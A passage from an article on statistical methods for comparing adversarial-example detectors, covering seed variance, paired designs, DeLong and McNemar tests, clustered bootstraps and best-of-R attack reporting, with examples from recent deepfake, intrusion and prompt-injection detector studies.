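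The TPR appears to be less stable. At an FPR of 5%, the same calculation gives attack noise of about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points on SVHN and 0.2 points on STL-10. If two detectors were one point apart on SVHN after one attack run each, a second pair of runs could easily reverse their order.

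## What published comparisons report about uncertainty

To interpret a lead of two or three points, readers need to know how much each score would change if the experiment were repeated, but papers often omit this. The best-documented case is research on certified robustness. In 2026, Le and Cao measured how much results in that field vary between training seeds and compared the variation with the gains reported in other papers.

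### Certified robustness across ten seeds

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the perturbation budget can alter a network's prediction for a given image. Certified robustness is the share of images for which it succeeds. Le and Cao used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, with a time limit of five minutes per image.

One study used ten small networks trained on MNIST and another ten trained to recognise frost in photographs of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their training seed, and a verifier checked each of them on the same 100 test images.

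| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation over seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

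Ordinary accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 points on the Mars images. This is partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together whatever the seed.

The standard deviation of 28.9 points comes from a single budget, 0.007, in a range where certified robustness falls steeply. The mean drops by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. The standard deviation therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the size of change that a network can withstand, which is 14% of the budget. At this budget, a network that typically withstands changes of 0.0065 may fail on most images, while a fairly similar network that typically withstands changes of 0.0075 may pass on most.

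Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 that proposed ways to raise certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, with a median of 5, so every gain was smaller than the largest standard deviation on each dataset. A chi-square test confirmed this clearly for MNIST. For the Mars images, the largest standard deviation, 11.8 points, was significantly above the second-largest gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not the largest gain of 9.9 points (p = 0.17).

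The test behind the Mars result used the largest of six standard deviations, which weakens the result. The other five, between 4.9 and 6.3 points, are larger than some of the eleven gains and smaller than others. The networks also had ordinary training, while many of the surveyed papers used networks trained specifically to be certifiable, and that training could make the spread larger or smaller. Nobody retrained the eleven papers' own methods for this study, so it cannot show that any particular gain was due to luck.

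The number of networks a paper averages also affects whether a gain could be luck. Suppose the standard deviation across networks is 6 points. If a paper trains one network per method, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. With 20 networks per method, that standard deviation falls to 1.9 points, and the same gain is unlikely to be chance.

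A researcher might instead train ten networks and publish the best. To test whether the best network's advantage would hold on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the budget. These estimates are rough because there were only ten networks. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

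They doubt that more test images would reduce the variation. That seems right for MNIST, where the seeds produced networks that really differ. On the Mars images, the weaker correlations suggest that some of the variation comes from testing on only 100 images, and a larger test set would reduce that part.

All of this variance comes from the training seed. The verifier does not search from random starting points as PGD does, so the 28.9 points do not indicate how much an attack's result would change in a second run. When Carmon and colleagues repeated PGD on a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier, the results varied by around 0.05 points.

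### Five comparisons from 2026

Some recent work on other kinds of detector handles uncertainty more carefully. Much of it concerns AI-generated media, where an attacker alters a fake so that a detector takes it for real. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated political video. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attacks on deepfake detectors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested whether images made to fool one of 60 deepfake detectors also fool the others. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacked three detectors that need no training. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that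 tries to override a language model's instructions.

| Study | What the researchers repeated | What their intervals cover | What they paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakiroglu and colleagues | Training, three runs for each of three methods | Choice of clips | Detectors attacked on the same clips |
| Korgialas and colleagues | The attack, with three seeds | Choice of images | Attacks, image by image, on one detector and dataset |
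| Mamede and colleagues | Nothing | Choice of detectors | All detectors scored the same attacked images |
| Demchenko and colleagues | No repeats mentioned | No intervals | All detectors scored the same attacked images |
| Shire and Kim | Training, with five seeds | Choice of prompts | Training with and without extra harmless examples |

The closest comparison in the video study was between a new detector, Tau-Anchor, and a version trained with a standard adversarial loss. At an attack budget of 4/255, the standard version missed 10.6 percentage points more of the 179 fakes that both had flagged before the attack. The 95% interval, 5.6 to 15.6 points, comes from a bootstrap, which recalculates the difference on random resamples of the clips, so it describes these two particular trained detectors.

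To check for luck in training, Cakiroglu and colleagues trained each version three times. Every Tau-Anchor run still flagged more of the attacked fakes than any standard run. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen in one out of 20 experiments, so it is modest extra evidence that Tau-Anchor is better.

The attacks on most of the other detectors used different clips, because attacking a fake that a detector already misses is pointless. This makes pairing difficult, but it hardly matters here because the gap is so large. At 2/255, Tau-Anchor still flagged 66.8% of the fakes, while the best published detector flagged 28.9%. One detector's scores also changed with the GPU model, which resampling clips cannot reveal.

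In the deepfake attack study, Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack three times per image and counted an image as broken if at least two runs broke it. They calculated intervals from the 713 images instead of the 2,139 separate results, which avoids treating three runs on one image as three different images. But a majority vote differs from both the average run and best-of-3. An image that breaks in 30% of runs has a 22% chance of breaking in at least two out of three, and a 66% chance of breaking at least once.

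One paper's new attack fooled a detector on 44.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for its predecessor. 74 images fooled the detector only under the new attack and 40 only under the old one. McNemar's test, which uses only these disagreements, gave p = 0.002. This image-by-image comparison is more informative than the separate 95% intervals, which overlap and could suggest a tie. The paper reports variation between seeds separately from the intervals, and the new attack's standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points.

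Korgialas and colleagues ran this test on only one detector and one of their two main image sets. On the other set, the same detector showed a 3.8-point lead, which they call a consistent ordering, not a significant gain. A low p-value also does not show why an attack is better. The new attack used about 13,400 passes through its networks per image and the old one used 9,500, so part of the lead may come from the extra computation.

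Success rates for attacks on language models can vary much more between runs, because the model samples its answers and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer is harmful. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) tested four jailbreak methods with five attack seeds each. In most configurations, the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds. In one, it varied by 50 points, partly because that test had only ten prompts.

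Monteuuis and colleagues also collected ten verdicts from the judge on each answer. Requiring all ten to agree lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. They call the single-verdict rates inflated, but the two rules measure different things. If the judge labels an answer harmful 90% of the time, that answer counts as a success 90% of the time under a single verdict, but only 35% of the time when all ten must agree.

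The ranking of methods stayed the same across seeds, and the study concludes that papers need not report the attack seed for qualitative comparisons. This advice is risky for methods with similar success rates. None of the attacks tested uses gradients, so the effect sizes do not carry over to PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

### When every detector scores the same images

Mamede and colleagues ran two attacks against each of their 60 detectors, applying each attack once to 2,000 fake images. One was a shortened AutoAttack. The other was an $L_\infty$ attack in the style of Carlini-Wagner that averages over random rotations, shifts and noise, so it draws random numbers at every step. Each detector then scored all 240,000 attacked images.

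For each attack this gives 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. The pairs are not independent, because each detector appears in 118 of them, so the researchers calculated their intervals by leaving out one detector at a time. The Carlini-Wagner-style attack fooled other detectors 12.3 points more often than AutoAttack did (95% interval 9.4 to 15.2 points).

That interval is for an average over many detectors. It cannot show whether one detector is harder to fool than another, because each was trained only once, as the researchers point out, and was tested with only one run of each attack.

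The averages also differ greatly from what a persistent attacker could achieve. An AutoAttack image made for one detector fooled another only 7% of the time on average, but for 92% of images, at least one of the versions made for the 59 other detectors worked. Best-of-R differs from a single run in the same way, except that its attempts come from different random starts instead of different detectors.

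Demchenko and colleagues used a similar design on a smaller scale. Their three detectors pass an image through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures. They flag the image as fake if the rebuilt copy is very close to the original. The attack is 20-step PGD with a random start, and it makes the copy worse. It targets the autoencoder rather than any one detector, so all three detectors could score the same attacked images.

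The study ranks a detector called RDD as the most robust, ahead of HFI and AEROBLADE. For each generator, it compared 100 fakes with 100 real photographs, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 for an AUROC near 0.5. The attack made detection unreliable at budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, an effect much larger than this error. RDD's advantage, which the researchers call slight, is less certain. The study doesn't report a paired confidence interval for it, but the code and data are public, so someone else could calculate one.

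### One number per detector

Suppose a table lists TPRs of 80% and 83% for two detectors tested on the same 1,000 attacked images. The binomial formula gives standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points, respectively. Readers still cannot tell how strong the evidence for a difference is without knowing how often the detectors disagree on individual images.

The standard error of the three-point difference depends on how many images both detectors miss, which the two numbers in the table don't show. If the second detector catches everything the first one does plus 30 more images, the standard error is only 0.5 points, and the lead is convincing. If the detectors never miss the same image, they disagree on 370 images, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the lead could well be chance.

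A single score also gives no information about how much the score changes when a detector is retrained. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited programs that detect intrusions from records of computer activity. On one dataset, five trained copies of a detector called NodLink scored between 0.00 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.32. Researchers who trained only one copy could have reported almost any score in that range.

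The reported number may also be the best of several attempts. Moon and colleagues inspected nine released programs and found that four used the test labels to choose a model or a threshold. They also trained four detector configurations 40 times each. The average score was 0.16 to 0.33 lower when they used the final saved version of each model than when they used the version that did best on the test data. The order of the detectors did not change, so a ranking can be right even when the scores are much too high.

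### A mean with an unexplained ±

Suppose a table gives 92.0 ± 0.6 for one detector and 91.0 ± 0.6 for another, each from five runs. If 0.6 is the standard deviation over attack runs, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.38 points. The first detector would probably still lead if the attack were repeated on the same images, but it might not on new images. With 1,000 images per detector and no pairing, the choice of images alone gives the difference a standard error of 1.2 points.

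If 0.6 is instead the standard error over five retrained detectors, the difference has a standard error of 0.85 points. The lead is then weak evidence that one training method is better, even on the same images. A reader who doesn't know what the ± stands for can't tell which interpretation is correct.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to state in a submission checklist what their error bars capture and how they calculated them. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) answers that each experiment was repeated ten times to account for "the factor of randomization", which could refer to several sources of randomness. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives a more useful answer, stating that a new seed redraws the data, the splits and the randomness in training. It also checks its 95% intervals on simulated runs. With 50 seeds, the intervals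 contained the true value 90% of the time, so intervals from three or five seeds need even more caution.

A standard deviation of zero across seeds can also mislead. Shire and Kim trained three detectors with five seeds each. One was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and its training gave the same solution every time. At its most favourable threshold, it wrongly flagged 24.1% of 872 harmless prompts from outside sources with every seed. But another sample of prompts would give a different rate, with a binomial standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so they also ran a bootstrap over the prompts. Their attacks were a fixed collection of texts, so they had no attack-run variance to measure.

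The other two detectors were fine-tuned language models. Their F1, a score that combines precision and TPR, stayed within 0.002 between seeds on the ordinary test set. But for one of these detectors, the thresholds that Shire and Kim selected on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A small ± on one score therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the detector's behaviour is stable.

Moon and colleagues ask authors to state which sources of randomness vary, which stay fixed, and whether an interval comes from resampling models, images or something else. They add that comparing two systems requires an interval for the difference between them, because a precise mean for each does not establish that they differ.

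### How common the omission is

These papers are examples and cannot be used to estimate how often research on adversarial-example detectors reports uncertainty. They may make such reporting look more common than it is, because papers that discuss uncertainty are easier to find than papers that never mention it.

Two 2026 audits examined how studies in neighbouring fields handle uncertainty. *SoK* (2026) covers 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Of these, 38 (58%) did not discuss multiple training runs or variance, six did so partially, and 22 (33%) reported multiple runs and analysed the variance. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 46 of 101 studies used significance tests. The most common number of replications was one, in 26 studies.

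Neither figure applies directly to detectors. The reinforcement-learning audit counts training runs, so a detector paper could meet its standard by retraining the detector five times and running the attack only once on each version. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets a standard that would cover this case, because it lists attack generators among the random components of an experiment and calls for multiple trials, a suitable statistical test and an effect size whenever an experiment has one.

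## How to test whether one detector beats another

The claim that detector A is better than detector B can mean at least four things, and testing each one requires repeating a different part of the experiment.

| Claim | What to repeat | What the interval has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on these images | The attack | New attack runs |
| A is better on new images of the same kind | The attack, on a large enough sample of images | The choice of images and the attack runs |
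| A's training method is better | The training of both detectors, then the attack on each trained copy | Training seeds as well |
| A holds up better against a persistent attacker | The complete best-of-R attack | The choice of images and the sets of restarts |

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, distinguish a trained model's true performance, which is its average over all the cases it might meet, from a training method's average performance over all the models it might produce. The second and third claims differ in the same way. Someone choosing between two finished detectors needs to know how those models perform, while someone proposing a new way to train detectors needs the average for the method. The difference can be large. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10, retraining changed the AUROC by about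 2.2 points and repeating the attack changed it by roughly 0.1, so someone who ran the attack fifty times on one trained copy would learn very little about the training method.

### Five runs of two detectors

Suppose a researcher runs a detector-blind attack five times on the same images and scores each run's outputs with both detectors. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

| Attack run | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
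|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.008 |
| Mean | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.008 |

The paired analysis uses only the last column. With $R$ runs, a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{R}},$$

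where $t$ is 2.78 for five runs. Here $s_d$ is 0.0007, so the interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.009.

An analysis that treats the ten scores as unrelated must use the spread within each detector's column, which is about ten times as large. The mean difference is still 0.008, but the interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.019, which includes zero.

Pairing helps because the two columns rise and fall together. The variance of a difference is

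$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The correlation between the columns is 0.996, so the covariance term cancels more than 99% of the variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that sharing seeds reduces the variance of the difference between two systems' results whenever those results are positively correlated across seeds. In Sharma's economic simulations, paired runs revealed differences that were inconclusive with the same number of independent runs.

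Without pairing, the ranking can depend on which runs a researcher compares. A's second run scored 0.928 and B's fourth scored 0.938, so comparing them puts B ahead by 0.010. Of the 20 possible comparisons between different runs, five put B ahead. Unpaired comparisons can easily occur when researchers run a new attack on their own detector and copy the older detector's score from an earlier paper.

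The narrow interval covers only new attack runs on the same images. Suppose the choice of images alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.005. The 95% interval for new images would then be about −0.002 to 0.018, and another hundred attack runs would hardly change it. The paired result supports the first claim in the table, but the evidence for the second is inconclusive.

Five runs are also too few to check the paired interval's assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the main evidence is that A won every run. If each run were a fair coin toss, one of the two detectors would win all five in one experiment out of 16.

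### Why runs times inputs is not the sample size

Miller warns that repeated results on the same item are not independent. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure each patient several times. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, the effective sample size is close to the number of measurements if those within a group are unrelated, and equals the number of groups if they are identical.

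The design effect covers the cases in between. With $m$ measurements per group and a correlation $\rho$ between measurements in the same group, the effective sample size is the total number of measurements divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing*, for example, 231 measurements came from 29 patients, about eight each. The correlation between measurements from the same patient was 0.262, which gave a design effect of 2.82, so the 231 measurements gave about as much information as 82 independent ones.

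Attack runs on the same image are usually much more alike than that. In the earlier example with an average success rate of 46%, the correlation between two runs on one image is 0.83, so ten runs per image give a design effect of 8.5.

Ignoring the variation between test sets can make a difference appear significant when there is none. Suppose A and B are equally good over all possible images, with the same spreads as in the five-run example. On any particular test set, one of them will be ahead by luck, typically by a few thousandths. The paired interval extends less than 0.001 on either side of the mean, so it would exclude zero in about 87% of experiments. More runs would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around a lead that exists only on those images.

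Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured a similar effect in cross-validation, which trains and tests a model several times on different parts of one dataset. They built pairs of models with equal expected performance and compared them with standard tests that treat each part's result as independent. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was about 19% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds. These percentages do not apply directly to repeated attacks on a fixed detector, because cross-validation also involves overlapping training sets. In both cases, though, each repetition adds results to the test without adding new data. Of the 210 published comparisons that Zeng and colleagues examined, 204 used tests that did not account for this.

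### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the standard test for whether a difference between two AUROCs extends to new images. The test accounts for both detectors having scored the same images, and it assumes no particular shape for the score distributions.

The calculation first gives each image a value. An adversarial image's value is the share of clean images that score below it, with ties counting half. In run 1 of the toy example with five clean and five adversarial images, the adversarial values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. Their average, 0.82, is the AUROC. A clean image's value is the share of adversarial images that score above it, again with ties counting half, and these values also average 0.82.

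Each detector gives every image its own value. The test subtracts B's value from A's for each image and measures how much these differences vary. With $m$ adversarial and $n$ clean images,

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_A - \mathrm{AUROC}_B}{\sqrt{s^2_{\mathrm{adv}}/m + s^2_{\mathrm{clean}}/n}},$$

where $s^2_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $s^2_{\mathrm{clean}}$ are the variances of the differences over the adversarial and the clean images. A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the two detectors find the same images hard, the differences vary little and even a small lead can be significant.

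Chen and colleagues checked the test by simulation. When two fixed models were equally good, it gave a false positive about 5% of the time, the intended rate, even with only 50 cases in each class. Earlier claims that the test was far too conservative came from studies that evaluated models on their own training data. The test is valid only for fixed models and for images that played no part in their training, so it doesn't cover retraining.

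The usual detector experiment breaks another of the test's assumptions, that the clean and adversarial images are independent. Researchers often make the adversarial images from the clean ones, and the formula's standard error can then be too large or too small. Nancy Obuchowski published a version for grouped data in 1997, and *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code for it. The user labels each row with its group, which for a detector would be the number of the original photograph.

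The code's worked example compares two readers of medical scans on 65 arteries from 36 patients. Their AUROCs were 0.984 and 0.985, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.010. The standard error of the difference was 0.007, about half of what it would have been if the readers had seen different patients.

The same method can handle repeated attack runs if each clean image is grouped with all its adversarial versions. If every run contributes the same number of adversarial images, the pooled AUROC equals the average of the runs' AUROCs.

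### McNemar's test at a fixed threshold

A detector in use either flags an image or doesn't, so a researcher may care more about the TPR at one threshold than about the AUROC. McNemar's test compares two detectors, each at a fixed threshold, using only the images on which they disagree.

Suppose detector A flags 830 of 1,000 adversarial images and detector B flags 800. Let $b$ be the number that only A flags and $c$ the number that only B flags. The test statistic is

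$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If $b$ is 70 and $c$ is 40, then $z$ is 2.86 and the p-value is 0.004. If $b$ is 200 and $c$ is 170, the lead is still 30 images, but $z$ is only 1.56 and the p-value is 0.12.

Software packages offer several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version and the one with a continuity correction were too conservative. Their false positive rates never reached 4%, when 5% was allowed. The formula above had a false positive rate over 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never over 5.4%. The mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, kept the rate at or below 5% in every scenario and was almost as good as the formula at finding real differences.

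The choice of version matters most when there are few disagreements. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients improved and six got worse, which gave an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. The versions converge as the number of disagreements grows. For a split of 74 to 40, Korgialas and colleagues got 0.0019 with the exact test, and the formula above gives 0.0015.

McNemar's test treats the detectors' thresholds as fixed, but researchers normally set them from a sample of clean images. With 2,000 calibration images and a target FPR of 5%, the actual FPR has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A detector whose threshold is slightly low by chance will flag more adversarial images and more clean ones, so researchers should also compare how many clean test images each detector flags.

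The test also needs one pair of detector outputs per image. If the attack is run several times, entering each run as a separate pair would repeat the mistake of using the number of runs times the number of inputs as the sample size.

### Resampling the images with all their runs

A bootstrap can handle repeated runs, linked clean and adversarial images, and uncertain thresholds together. For two detectors and several attack runs, it works like this:

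1. Draw as many original photographs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each photograph drawn, take its clean version, its adversarial versions from all runs, and both detectors' scores for all of them.
3. If the result is a TPR at a fixed FPR, and the thresholds come from these clean images, set both thresholds again.
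4. Calculate each detector's average result over the runs, and subtract B's from A's.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The second step keeps each photograph's results together. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of skipping this step. Their data came from blood tests on pigs, but some of their simulations were structured much like an attack experiment. In each of these simulated datasets, 60 of the 100 animals had one negative sample and five positive ones, like one clean image and five adversarial versions of it. The other 40 had six negative samples.

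When nearly all the variation was between animals, 95% intervals from an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual measurements, contained the true AUROC in only 63% to 65% of cases. Keeping each animal's measurements together raised this to 94%. When the animals hardly differed, both methods were close to 95%, so grouping did almost no harm. Pang and colleagues also tried resampling the measurements within each animal, which widened the intervals, sometimes so much that they contained the true AUROC in 99% of cases.

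Like the binomial formula, this bootstrap includes attack noise that affects each image separately. It misses any shift that affects every image in a run, such as one from a shared random start. The researcher can allow for such shifts by adding $s_d^2/R$, calculated from the paired differences between runs, to the bootstrap variance. In the five-run example, this would increase the variance by only 0.4%.

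### How many runs and how many images

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that conference checklists ask for seeds and settings but do not answer the question of how many runs are enough. A small pilot experiment can. Let $s$ be the pilot's standard deviation of the difference between the detectors for a single run, and let $\delta$ be the smallest lead worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding such a lead at the 5% level, the number of runs is roughly

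$$R = 7.8\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In the five-run example with pairing, $s$ is 0.0007. For a lead of 0.008, the formula requires less than one run, so five runs were more than enough for a claim about those images. If the attacks on the two detectors had been unrelated, $s$ would have been 0.0105 and the researcher would have needed about 14 runs for each detector.

A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With five unrelated runs for each detector, the true value could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.9 times the measured one, so the right number of runs could be from about 6 to 50. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer. The researcher should also fix the number before looking at the main results, because adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive much more likely.

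For a claim about new images, the first step is to check whether more attack runs would make the estimated difference more precise. In the example, the choice of images contributes a variance of 0.000025 to the difference, and a single attack run adds 0.0000005, or 2% as much. Even unlimited runs would leave the standard error at about 0.005. Reducing it to 0.002 would take 6.25 times as many images.

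The balance can be very different when chance affects each answer much more, as in Wang's example of language models on a programming test with 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, a lead had to be about 11 percentage points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

The benefit of pairing also depends on how many images the two detectors share. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) has a formula for two robots tested on $K$ random set-ups each, with $J$ trials per set-up:

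$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2\left[(1-p)\,\sigma^2 + B/J\right]}{K}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of set-ups that both robots are tested on, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between set-ups, and $B$ is the variance between trials. For detectors, the set-ups would be images and the trials would be attack runs. Sharing half of the images removes half of the first term, and sharing all of them removes it.

That is too optimistic for most detectors, because the formula assumes that a hard image is equally hard for both. The measured reductions for ordinary image classifiers are smaller. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same images before and after a change. For digital corruptions, pairing reduced the variance of the difference to about a third of its unpaired value. On two other image collections, it reduced the variance only to 55% and 87%,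 and under the most extreme changes it hardly reduced it at all.

If the claim concerns a training method, the experimenter has to choose how many copies of each detector to train. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained three. If the two methods are equally good, the chance that every copy from the new method beats every copy from the other is one in 20 with three copies of each, one in 70 with four, and one in 252 with five.

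### Choosing the best seed, and testing many detectors

In the five-run example, B's best run scored 0.938, above A's average of 0.936. A researcher who reported B's best run and A's average would conclude that B is better. On average, the highest of five normally distributed results lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten lies 1.54 above it. B's best of five would typically be 0.0085 above its mean, slightly more than A's real lead.

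Using test data to choose a version of the detector has the same effect. Moon and colleagues found that this raised the scores of intrusion detectors by 0.16 to 0.33. To check whether the chosen versions were really better, they scored each of 40 trained copies at the stopping point that worked best on average for the other 39. These scores differed from those of the final versions by at most 0.04, so most of the gain had come from choosing each copy's stopping point by its own test score. A researcher can avoid this by choosing seeds and settings on one set of images and reporting results on another, with new attack runs.

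Testing many detectors creates a similar bias, even if each test is correct. Suppose a new detector is no better or worse than nine older ones. If the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. Comparing the new detector with a single rival on three attacks, three datasets and two scores takes 18 tests, which raises the chance to 60%. These figures are approximate because the tests in a real experiment share images and so aren't independent.

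Holm's procedure corrects for testing several comparisons at once. The researcher sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results are significant and the other two are not, although 0.03 would have been significant if it were the only test.

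The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the researcher made. Mamede and colleagues, for instance, applied it to all 19 of their tests, including six that appear only in the supplement. The researcher can exempt the most important comparison by naming it in advance, together with the attack, the dataset and the score.

### Detector-aware attacks need equal effort

If an attack doesn't take the detector into account, every detector can score the same saved images, so a paired comparison is easy. An attack that targets the detector as well produces different images for each one, so the comparison can't be fully paired.

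The researcher can use the same original photographs to attack both detectors and compare the outcomes photograph by photograph, which removes some of the variation caused by the choice of photographs. Using the same random starts also takes no extra computation, but it helps only if the two attacks tend to succeed from the same starts. The researcher should choose the number of runs from a pilot with the detector-aware attack, since a detector-blind pilot would probably give a standard deviation that is far too small.

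A fair comparison also needs an equally thorough attack on each detector. Using the same settings doesn't ensure this, because a step size that works well against one detector may work poorly against another. The researcher should tune each attack separately, with the same number of trials, on images outside the test set. For example, a researcher who tries 20 combinations of step size, loss function and weight against the older detector should also try 20 against the new one.

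Giving the attacks on two detectors equal computing time can unfairly make the slower detector look robust. If one detector runs the classifier 30 times for each image, every attack step against it takes about 30 times as long, so the attack gets only about a thirtieth of the steps in the same time. Using equal numbers of steps, restarts and tuning trials avoids this problem, and reporting the computing time as well lets readers judge how much computation an attacker would need.

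The video study by Cakiroglu and colleagues shows how difficult it is to attack every detector with equal effort. They attacked their own detector and its closest rival on the same 225 fakes, but most of the others on no more than ten fakes per video generator. They used PGD, APGD and Square Attack against published detectors. Against the new detector, they used PGD on every clip but Square Attack on only 20 clips in each direction. The difference in attacks probably mattered little, because the two extra attacks broke just one of 196 fakes that PGD had not. Still, researchers should attack a new detector with at least as much effort as its rivals, because its designers have an interest in the result.

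They attacked only fakes that a detector had already flagged, so they multiplied the share that stayed flagged by the detector's original TPR. Their own detector flagged 77.9% of fakes at first, and 85.8% of the attacked ones stayed flagged at 2/255, which gives 66.8%. Without the multiplication, a detector that flags only a few obvious fakes could appear very robust.

One useful check is to double the number of attack steps and restarts used against both detectors. If detector A's score stays the same and detector B's drops, the attack on B had not converged, so B faced a weaker attack than A did in the original comparison. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the attacks were strong enough, because an attack with a badly chosen loss function can fail no matter how long it runs.

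### If only the worst case matters

An attacker can keep trying and needs only one altered image that works, which is a good reason to report a detector's score after the strongest attack (best-of-$R$). Some security researchers would say this is the right score and that averages over attack runs are irrelevant. But best-of-$R$ is still statistically uncertain because it comes from a limited number of random starts on a limited sample of images, and it also depends on $R$.

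An image escapes a detector if its altered version fools both the classifier and the detector. Suppose 10% of images escape detector A with probability 0.5 on each attempt and the rest never do. Suppose also that every image escapes detector B with probability 0.02 on each attempt.

| Attempts per image | Images that escape A | Images that escape B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
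| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

B looks better with one attempt, the two are equal with five, and A is far better with 100. A paper that reports "the worst case" without giving $R$ could support any of these conclusions. The result also depends on the range of attacks. In the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, the two attacks had average success rates of 7% and 20%. The rate rose to 64% for an attacker who could choose the best image from both attacks and many source detectors, even without source detectors that closely resembled the target.

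With 1,000 images and ten attempts per image, the results in the table have standard errors of about 0.9 percentage points for A and 1.2 for B. Nearly all of A's error comes from the choice of images, because ten attempts find almost every image that can escape detection. B's error comes from the attack's randomness, since every image has the same 18.3% chance of escaping in ten attempts. Repeating the experiment on the same images would therefore change B's result much more than A's.

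Measuring this does not require running the whole best-of-R attack many times. If a researcher makes $n$ attempts on an image and $k$ of them succeed, the chance that at least one of $R$ attempts drawn from them succeeds is

$$1 - \binom{n-k}{R}\bigg/\binom{n}{R}.$$

For an image with two successes in 20 attempts, the best-of-10 value is 76%. Averaging these values over all images gives the best-of-10 rate, and resampling the images gives an interval for it. The same attempts give the rate for any $R$ up to $n$, but no larger, so the researcher can publish the whole curve over that range.

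### What to report

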